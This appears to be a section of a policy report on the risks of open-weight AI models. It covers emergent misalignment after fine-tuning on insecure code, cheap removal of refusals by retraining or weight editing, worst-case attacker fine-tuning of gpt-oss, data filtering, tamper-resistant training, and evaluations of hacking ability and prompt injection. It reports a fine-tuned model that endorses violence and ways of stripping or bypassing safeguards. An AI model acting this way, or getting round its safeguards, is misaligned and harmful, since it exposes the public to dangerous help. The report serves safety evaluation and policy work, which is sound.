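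### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

The experiment used two versions of each open model, one trained on 5,400 examples of insecure code and the other on secure code, and everything was run twice with different random seeds. Each training run made only 43 updates, which changed a small set of added weights and left the model's own weights alone. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. When completing a sentence about what the writer would do after a betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1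 trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun, while the version trained on secure code described ending the friendship.

Schreiber and Goldstein defined emergent misalignment as a significant gap between the two versions' average scores, which excludes the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two of the 12 open models had such a gap in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points). Three others had a significant gap in one run, and neither gpt-oss model had one in either run.

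DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are large mixture-of-experts models, so this is direct evidence about the design used in today's strongest open models. It is less clear why these two were affected. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap, and argue that size matters more than architecture. But they measured size by total parameters, and every open model in their study with more than 70 billion parameters is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B have fewer active parameters (37 billion and 22 billion) than the dense Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the effect in only one run.

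The misalignment usually appeared late in training. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill in both runs but showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. However, early stopping may hide some of the change, because the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when given adversarial prompts.

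The choice of training data also makes a large difference. Training on reckless medical advice lowered the alignment scores of all 12 models, although many of the test sentences were about safety and harm, and so were close to what the models had been taught. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for a dense model, Llama-3.3-70B, after training on risky financial data. Misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2 out of 100, and the score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

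Scores like these can be high because a model is malfunctioning, even if it has no harmful tendency. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an image model trained on a narrow set of pictures of faces described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture it was shown. The automated judge gave this answer a misalignment score of 95, though a model that was simply broken could have produced it.

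### Deliberate refusal removal

The most systematic measurements of refusal removal come from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by the research group FAR.AI. The group tested dense Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and dense Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It removed refusals by a small amount of retraining and, separately, by editing the weights directly without training. It then measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how well it answered harmless multiple-choice questions on related science.

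Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 per cent. The alteration hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with model size in both versions, from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. The original models had evidently been trained to refuse dangerous requests without losing the underlying knowledge.

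FAR.AI estimates how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its compliance rate by its accuracy. For a large model with 85 per cent accuracy, raising compliance from 5 to 95 per cent increases the estimate from 0.04 to 0.81. A smaller model with 55 per cent accuracy reaches only 0.52 at 95 per cent compliance. Removing refusals therefore helps a user more when the model is larger. These estimates are too high, though, because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so a fully compliant model that answered at random would still score 0.25.

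Retraining models to remove refusals usually lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit, which also removed refusals, left quality almost unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found similar results in smaller mixture-of-experts models. In the *RASET* experiments, they changed less than 1 per cent of the parameters in five models with 7 to 42 billion parameters. On average, the altered models gave coherent and specific harmful answers to 50.5 per cent of test requests. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported a pilot study of terrorist misuse in which open-weight models with their refusals removed had almost no guardrails left.

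FAR.AI's finding that the danger grows with model size may not apply directly to a model such as Kimi K3. K3 has about 27 times as many total parameters as active ones, and tests of dense models can't show which count would predict the danger.

### Lower and upper bounds

Because refusals are easy to remove, a safety test of an unmodified model shows only the minimum that a determined user could obtain. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place and calls its safeguard results "a lower bound" because they measure misuse "through prompting alone".

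Testers can get closer to the maximum by modifying the model themselves and keeping whichever version performs best. If *C* is the harmful capability that someone can obtain, then

$$C_{\text{untouched}} \le C_{\text{testers' best version}} \le C_{\text{any user's best version}}$$

The testers' result is only a lower bound on how capable the model could become through modification. How close they get to the maximum depends on their skill, data, time and budget, and careless fine-tuning could make a dangerous model look harmless. The maximum can also rise after release as better training data and software appear, even though the downloaded file stays the same.

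Evaluators who test a model only before it is modified can badly underestimate its capabilities. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss-120b initially scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, it scored above an expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe playing the part of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

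The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same. The team then trained separate versions for biology and hacking with the in-house software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

#### Biology

The researchers trained the biology version to search the web while working through problems. The training data included public question sets, material from experts, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which, in biology, a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

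| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against humans | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (experts' consensus) | Below both | Below |
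| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

The model answered written questions well but was much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that a text-only model is of limited use for visual laboratory work. This limitation wouldn't apply to a multimodal model.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

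#### Hacking

The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line and a web browser. On harder, professional-level challenges kept out of training, its score rose by less than the margin of error and ended up 3 percentage points below o3's. Without hints, every model scored zero on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used to test whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish.

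Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals added nothing. Browsing gave useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which the model's earlier training was already meant to correct. Imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several attempts at each step gained no more than 4 points.

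The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live network.

#### The release decision

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version was generally the best of the open models, but the comparison probably exaggerates its lead because the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools.

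OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area even after fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release it. They also point out that a series of models could each add very little risk and still reach a dangerous level together, so a developer has to consider the absolute risk as well as how much each release adds.

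METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method in advance and made 17 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review.

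The test was still a serious attempt at a worst case, because few attackers have training software as good as OpenAI's. But the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. METR notes that the test did not cover better-resourced actors. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights for others to build on.

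### Stronger open models since gpt-oss

The capability comparison is now out of date. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months after o3. A developer using the gpt-oss argument today would compare its model with much stronger open models, so it could use the same argument to justify releasing a far more capable model.

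*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, shows how the hacking ability of open-weight models has changed. Forkast reported that K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and reached step 17 on average. K3 did this as Moonshot had built it, whereas gpt-oss completed none of OpenAI's five cyber ranges even after special training. The two models were tested on different ranges, so the results aren't directly comparable.

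Later evidence also weakens any general conclusion that extra training adds little hacking ability. Post-training alone seems to have made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, although Z.ai probably had far more data and computing power than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

### Cost and scale

A very large model is expensive to retrain in full. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For Kimi K3 that comes to

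2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 TB

which would fill about 560 H100 processors before counting any working memory. The same method needs about 16 GB for a model with 1 billion parameters, which fits on a single processor.

Light fine-tuning avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. K3's weights take about 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, so 18 H100s could hold them, again not counting working memory. Two university researchers, Schreiber and Goldstein, used light fine-tuning on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, and 43 updates were enough to change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

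Editing the weights directly can take even less compute. *SEAL* (2026), a proposed defence for mixture-of-experts models, notes that this kind of attack requires running the model but not training it. Someone with the hardware to run K3 therefore already has most of what they need to make such an edit.

Software can be a bigger obstacle than hardware. FAR.AI's toolkit could remove refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight H100s, but it didn't support compressed weights or training across several servers. FAR.AI had to write separate code to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama and could not apply the direct edit to it. These are limits of one toolkit in 2025, and better software could remove them.

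Few published figures exist for the cost of modifying released weights. The seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study is for a hypothetical attacker trying to add dangerous skills, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of removing refusals. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1 million buys 400,000 GPU-hours, about 8 per cent of the 5.0 million Meta used to train Llama 4 Scout. Someone who starts from released weights benefits from the developer's far larger investment for free and can rent processors for the extra work.

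Only the first person to modify a model has to pay for the modification. Once that person publishes the altered weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run them, or an account with a company that hosts them. A model's size therefore protects best against attempts to add difficult new skills, which require expensive data and training. It protects much less against refusal removal. Larger models cost more to alter, but they also contain more knowledge that users could get from them once refusals are removed.

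## Measures taken before release

Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model and the developer can't monitor or repair the copies, so any protection the developer wants to add has to come before release. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model in a way meant to make its safeguards hard to remove. It can also delay releasing the weights so that others can test the model and fix software it might attack.

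### Filtering biology out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it out. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons.

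Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of terms such as "pathogen", which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter dropped documents that scored above a set threshold.

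The classifier read less than a tenth of the data, so it used only 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. This share would be lower for a larger model, because filtering the same text takes the same amount of computation whatever the model's size. For a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, it would be about 0.06 per cent.

The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main part of pre-training and 9.36 per cent from a final phase that used more specialised data. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced removals to 4.96 per cent, clearing nearly half of the documents the blocklist had caught. A keyword filter alone therefore probably discards a lot of ordinary science.

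The models were dense and text-only, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The team measured their knowledge related to biological threats with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side.

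The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the harder version. Their scores on general tests fell only slightly, but those tests did not cover virology or medical genomics, where an honest user would be most likely to notice the missing knowledge.

#### Resistance to retraining

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the documents it had used to build the blocklist. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected only by post-training methods could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

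This attack is modest in absolute terms. Its 300 million tokens are about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data would be a bigger obstacle than computing, because the WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would also need more dangerous documents, since researchers chose these to be fairly harmless. It is unknown how much knowledge more dangerous documents would restore.

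#### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little when a person could easily find the information by searching for it directly. This argument is weaker for a novice who can find a paper but not understand it. Newer models also accept far more text than one abstract. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up to 1 million tokens, enough for about a hundred papers of 10,000 tokens each.

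Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Earlier studies found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. The team also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the threat-related questions.

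A multimodal model would need a filter that also checks images, because a list of words can't catch a laboratory diagram with a harmless caption. The experiment included no images or mixture-of-experts models, although the principle of withholding documents doesn't depend on routing.

By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

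### Moonshot's cuts to hacking data

According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot published a comparison of the model with and without these removals.

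Moonshot measured the effect using its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and Constantin reports the results. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice with the usual defences switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
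| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the model would have scored 57.2 points above K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model still scored 47.7 points above K3.

The effect may be somewhat larger than this suggests, because three attempts push the scores of strong models towards 100 per cent. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The share of tasks solved within three attempts is then

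$$1-(1-p)^3$$

The scores of 33.3, 90.5 and 81.0 per cent correspond to values of *p* of about 0.13, 0.54 and 0.43. By this measure, the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the gain. This is only a rough correction because real tasks differ in difficulty, but most of the gain remains with or without it.

Maier specifies that Moonshot made the data cuts in mid-training, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so anything K3 learned about security in its original pre-training was probably still there. The Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) describes the cuts more broadly, as covering the "training corpus" and reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start. Moonshot's result is therefore weak evidence about what full filtering of hacking material would achieve, and it doesn't show how much retraining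 would restore the lost 9.5 points.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. Attackers could use the DeepSeek model instead, so the cuts probably did little to limit the capabilities available to them. A standard based on other companies' models also loosens as those models improve, and OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models has the same weakness.

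### What defenders lose

People who protect software need many of the skills that Moonshot tried to reduce in its model. A security team has to find flaws before attackers do, and often has to build a working attack to show that a flaw is serious. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review.

Hosted models can be a poor substitute for open-weight models in defensive work. The German article *GLM-5.3* mentions a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project who asked a commercial model to analyse a flaw in the project's own code, but the model refused. A defender running an open-weight model could remove such refusals, but would find it harder to teach the model skills it never learned.

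Moonshot's test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so its scores don't show how much the cuts reduced the model's defensive ability. A useful comparison would also measure how well both versions find flaws and write correct repairs. The cuts would be much harder to justify if they reduced the model's ability to repair flaws as much as its ability to exploit them.

In biology, the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found may help honest users. A vaccine researcher could give a filtered model the relevant papers and still get help, though an attacker could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could also connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted person is using it.

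### Why hacking is harder to separate

Specialist biology depends heavily on facts that appear in relatively few documents. A model that was never trained on text about a particular laboratory method can't easily work it out from general chemistry. Hacking depends more on skills that every good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, following how a program uses memory and working out why it crashed. Programmers can learn to avoid a mistake by reading a description of a repaired flaw, and attackers can use the same description to look for that mistake in other software.

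Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3, a text-only model, is consistent with this. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company added training that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than Z.ai had intended. By Z.ai's own figures, the model's score for finding flaws rose from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, while its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The first score had less room to rise, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they still suggest that a developer can't easily teach a model to find flaws without also teaching it to exploit them.

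Missing hacking skill may also be easier to restore than filtered biology knowledge. A computer can check within minutes whether an attack on a test program worked, so a model can practise on public software with known flaws and learn from its successes. Checking a biological method may require a laboratory and weeks of work, so a person who wants to restore biology knowledge needs good documents. Restoring hacking skill would still take considerable computing power for a model as large as K3.1 Pro.

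A developer could filter much more aggressively and remove most code that deals with memory, networks or operating systems, but that would damage the programming ability that many customers want. Moonshot kept its general programming tasks, which left the model skilled enough to solve 81 per cent of the company's exploit test.

### Training safeguards to survive tampering

A developer can try to make knowledge hard to reach instead of withholding it. One method is circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer adds small sets of weights to several layers and trains them on both harmless and harmful text. The training keeps the model's internal vectors for harmless text close to the originals, and pushes the vectors for harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals.

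For example, training might change the vector (3, 4) to (4, −3). The dot product of the two vectors is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the new vector has no component in the old direction. A later layer that relies on the old direction would receive none of the harmful information.

Latent adversarial training simulates an attacker with an automated search that changes the model's internal vectors to draw out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to resist these changes. A related method, TAR, simulates attacks that change the weights instead, which is closer to what someone with a downloaded model would do.

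Early results were encouraging. A 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues ranked circuit breaking as the best available method for resisting tampering, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found that latent adversarial training could add a modest improvement. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Two of the studies they cite found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

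In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company adapting such a model for legitimate purposes could therefore remove the protection by accident. One explanation is that post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it available again.

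Combining the two approaches worked better. Circuit breaking made the filtered models resist answering questions about biological threats even when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Filtering alone could not do this, but it made the missing knowledge slow to relearn. No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the abstract in the prompt, because the fine-tuning disabled circuit breaking and the abstract supplied the missing facts.

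O'Brien and colleagues tested these combinations only on their small dense models, so the results may not carry over to large mixture-of-experts models.

### Holding back the weights

A developer can also announce a model, or offer it as a service, before publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, the developer keeps the controls of a hosted service and can fix problems that users report, so that the first downloadable version includes the corrections.

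Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and published the weights on 28 August. In the meantime, according to eWeek, it restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

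Delaying a model's release can give defenders time to repair software. With its announcement, Z.ai launched a public record of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The projects' maintainers had at least two weeks to work on repairs before attackers could run GLM-5.3 privately. These repairs still protect the software after the release, because modifying the model's weights cannot undo them.

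Two weeks is a short time for that many repairs, though. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes a longer head start. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

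It is less clear that the delay made GLM-5.3 itself safer. Z.ai released the weights on schedule, and according to the German article on the release, outsiders can't judge what the extra two weeks achieved. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to bypass the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is a good reason to doubt that the extra work on safeguards achieved much. Anyone who downloaded the weights could easily have removed even strong refusals.

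Moonshot's interval for K3.1 Pro was about as long. When the service began, the company had already cut the hacking data and set a target release date, which it met almost exactly. The interval let outsiders try the model but doesn't seem to have changed the release.

Pre-release test results have had mixed effects. Moonshot changed the training data because of its measurements of K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's fine-tuning study supported its decision to release gpt-oss. TechInformed reports that the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The institutes had also found K3 well behind the strongest closed models at writing exploits, so Moonshot may have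 considered the risk acceptable.

Testers' access determines what they can learn during such an interval. Testers using an ordinary hosted service can't test what the model would do after someone modified its weights. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. A few trusted testers who are given the weights can examine the altered versions that others are likely to make, while the developer still has time to cancel the release.

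## Independent evaluations of capabilities and safeguards

Developers choose which of their own safety results to publish, so tests by governments and outside laboratories are an important check. Between July and December 2026, outside testers examined several Chinese open-weight models, mostly for hacking ability.

Such tests can address three separate questions: what a model can do, how it responds to harmful requests, and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. A model may be able to write an attack but refuse to, or may readily write one that criminals could get elsewhere.

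### GLM-5.2: refusing questions but not tasks

CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2, a text-only model, on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. Its main hacking test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The test checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The score is the share of these signs found across all 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, an average of about 3.4 of the 16 signs per flaw.

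The table gives some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
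| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

GLM-5.2 was about level with the closed models in science and mathematics, where all four models scored above 90 per cent, but well behind them in hacking and in rewriting whole programs. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends heavily on which skill a tester measures.

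To compare models over time, CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on several tests, adjusting for task difficulty. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has a chance of about 91 per cent. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

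In the first of its two refusal tests, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with offensive hacking in 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, judging by how many relevant keywords they contained, so an attacker who gets round a refusal may still get a poor answer.

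CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, with up to 300 turns for each. GLM-5.2 never refused.

CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards react to openly malicious wording. Security researchers routinely build exploits for a supplied copy of V8, so such a task doesn't signal bad intent. The comparison doesn't fully establish this explanation, because the tasks and the requests also differed in form. The tasks were long and involved tools, while the requests needed a single answer. A tester could separate the two effects by giving a model the same exploit task with and without a stated malicious purpose.

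Whatever the cause, an attacker can leave their purpose out of the request. A high refusal rate on openly malicious questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to work as a hacking agent.

GLM-5.2 did better on agent security. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, it needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than against the closed US models.

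### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

On 23 July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

K3 was even further behind in complete attacks. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's overall score came entirely from earlier stages, such as making the program crash.

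The institutes also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt ended when the model completed the attack or had used 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had completed it before AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, also called Mythos Preview, succeeded in six.

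Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

The range was also easier to attack than a well-defended company network. It had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers had built in a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and directed it to do so. They caution that their rating of K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

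### The gap in months

Evaluators also measure how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from some that a data analyst could solve to eight that require at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another text-only model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

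The second test was The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore trailed the strongest closed models by more than seven months on this test, so the headline range for the gap fits GLM-5.2 better.

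AISI considers the evidence from cyber ranges weaker than the evidence from short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A model that stalls partway through an attack may lack a particular hacking skill or may be bad at sustaining a long plan, and the number of steps it completed doesn't show which. AISI also says its set-up probably underestimated the open models' capabilities slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

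The open models were cheaper to run at their developers' prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give an open model many more attempts, which would partly offset its lower success rate.

How much a six-month lag matters also depends on how much closed models improved in those six months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would show similar advances.

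### Safeguards switched on or off

For its capability tests, CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 so that interruptions would not lower their scores. For its refusal and hijacking tests, it used the public versions of closed models. In every test, GLM-5.2's only safeguards were the refusals trained into its weights.

These choices suit the questions CAISI was asking, but they make the results easy to misread. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench in a version that most people can't use. Someone trying to write exploits through the public service might get much less done before a filter blocked them. The gap in hacking ability available to the public could therefore be much smaller than the gap in scores, and the open model might even offer more.

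The refusal tests compare a closed model plus its filters with an open model alone, so they show what an ordinary user of each would encounter, but not which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place. Removing them would probably make little difference for hacking, because the model didn't refuse any of the exploit tasks, but it could make a larger difference in biology, where the model declined some requests.

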